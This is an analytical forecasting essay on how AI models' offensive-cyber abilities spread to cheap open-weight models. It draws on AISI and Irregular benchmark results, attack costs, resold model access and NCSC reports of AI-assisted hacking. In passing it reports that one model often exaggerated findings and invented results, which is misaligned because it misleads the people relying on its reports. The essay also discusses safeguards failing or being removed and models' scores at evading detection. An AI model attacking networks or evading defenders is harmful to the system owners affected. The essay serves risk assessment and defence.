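The threshold that matters depends on whether an attacker can keep trying. If K3's true success rate is 10% and attempts are independent, seven attempts give a better than even chance of at least one success, and 22 give a 90% chance. But one success in ten attempts is consistent with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. At 1%, an attacker would need 69 attempts for an even chance.

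Evaluators switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary users could not necessarily have got the same results in April. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the tests. The test scores therefore understate the practical difference between the two dates.

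Results on a second benchmark followed a similar sequence. CyScenarioBench is a set of long hacking scenarios written by Irregular, a security company. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that every publicly evaluated model scored zero on it at the end of 2025. Closed models first succeeded in early 2026, and K3 followed in the summer. The best closed models were still much more reliable. Anthropic's Mythos 5, for instance, completed 36.7% of its runs.

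AISI has since set a much higher frontier threshold. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The success rate went from zero to 100%, so forecasters had no intermediate score to warn them.

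If open-weight models first succeed on Zero Energy 3.6 to 7 months after 1 December, the spread date would fall between late March and the start of July 2027. Counting from GPT-6 Astra's release instead would make it earlier. The estimate assumes that an open developer can match a sudden jump as quickly as a gradual improvement, which Moonshot only partly managed with K3.

### Cheap models and the number of attacks

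A forecast of how many attacks will succeed depends on cost as well as ability:

expected successes = (budget / cost per attempt) × chance of success

AISI compared the costs of pairs of models on tasks that both solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. A budget of $1,000 would pay for 80 successful tasks with the closed model and about 3,600 with the open one. The cost advantage was much smaller for GLM-5.2, which cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6.

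On harder tasks, the cheaper model may have no advantage. In The Last Ones, V4-Pro did not get as far as Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not at the frontier even then. Attackers need the best model available to break into one well-defended network, but may do better with a cheap model when looking for thousands of poorly defended ones.

The attacks reported in late 2026 were mostly of the second kind. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to models. The NCSC said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind. It also said good security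 practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

When access to closed models is resold, a capability can spread before any open-weight model has it. A forecaster who dates a capability's spread from the release of an open-weight model that matches it assumes that the developers of closed models can keep attackers out until then. The November report is evidence that they can't always, although it doesn't show how many of the attacks used resold access.

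In June, the security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that attacks using powerful AI models could come within months, as reported in Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). The rise in attacks began about three months later, so the agencies were right about the timing. But their warning was about frontier models, and cheap open models were enough for many of the attacks.

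Recorded software vulnerabilities are another measure of volume. Researchers and companies recorded more than 100,000 in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

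The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploited held steady, but the number rose because the total grew. Attackers exploited 1.4% of the flaws recorded in 2026, or roughly 1,400, compared with fewer than 700 of those recorded in 2025. The 2026 figure may rise further, since attackers have had less time to use the most recent flaws.

The number of vulnerabilities found depends on how hard people searched as well as how capable their models were. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organizations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Anthropic had just begun a project that provided up to $100 million in model credits for finding flaws. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with similar spending.

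The maintainers of curl, which is widely used and heavily audited software, had reportedly already run several AI scanners on their code. Mythos Preview then found just one more flaw, of low severity. A forecaster who treated the rise in recorded flaws as a rise in capability would repeat the mistake of confusing more attempts with better models. Part of the increase is also good news, because defenders can fix the flaws they know about.

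### When the frontier trend overpredicts harm

The number of exploited vulnerabilities roughly doubled in a year when AISI's 4.7-month doubling time implied almost sixfold growth in task length. The two quantities have different units, so there is no reason to expect them to grow at the same rate. Still, a forecaster who assumed that harm would rise in proportion to task length would have greatly overestimated the harm.

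Cost explains only part of the difference. Few criminals would spend $100,000 on an attack like the one on HAWK, which harmed no one because nobody had deployed HAWK. But GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run on Zero Energy cost an estimated $50 and took 5 hours 18 minutes, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). At that price, most attackers who could get the model without its safeguards could afford to use it.

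Attackers' skill is also still a limit. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes a model that often exaggerated its findings and invented results, so the people using it had to check its work. A false claim only lowers the model's score in an automatically scored test, but in a real attack someone has to find out which claims are true, and a novice may be unable to. The paper also cites the NCSC's view that current models' attacks tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect.

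This makes defences the hardest limit to judge from test results. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs of Zero Energy, as Constantin (2026) also reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. However, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The test shows that stronger security controls alone may not keep out such a model, but it gives little evidence of how the model would do against people who notice an intruder and respond.

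Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on several offensive cyber skills. Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from Sol's 94%, and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85%. On evading detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

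One weak skill can cancel out much of the progress in the others. Suppose an attack requires one success in each of the first two skills and must avoid detection at three points. If Irregular's scores were independent probabilities, the older model would succeed 11% of the time and Astra 14%. With evasion at 52%, further improvement in the other two skills could not raise Astra's success rate above 14%.

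These limits may not last, and the next model could invalidate a forecast that relies on them. On the day AISI published the Zero Energy results, the UK's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models changes the risk calculation for all organizations. AISI is adding active defences to its simulated networks, which should make it possible to measure how models' ability to evade them changes over time. Until then, the public evidence on evasion is little more than Irregular's two nearly identical scores, which are too few to show whether that skill has stalled.
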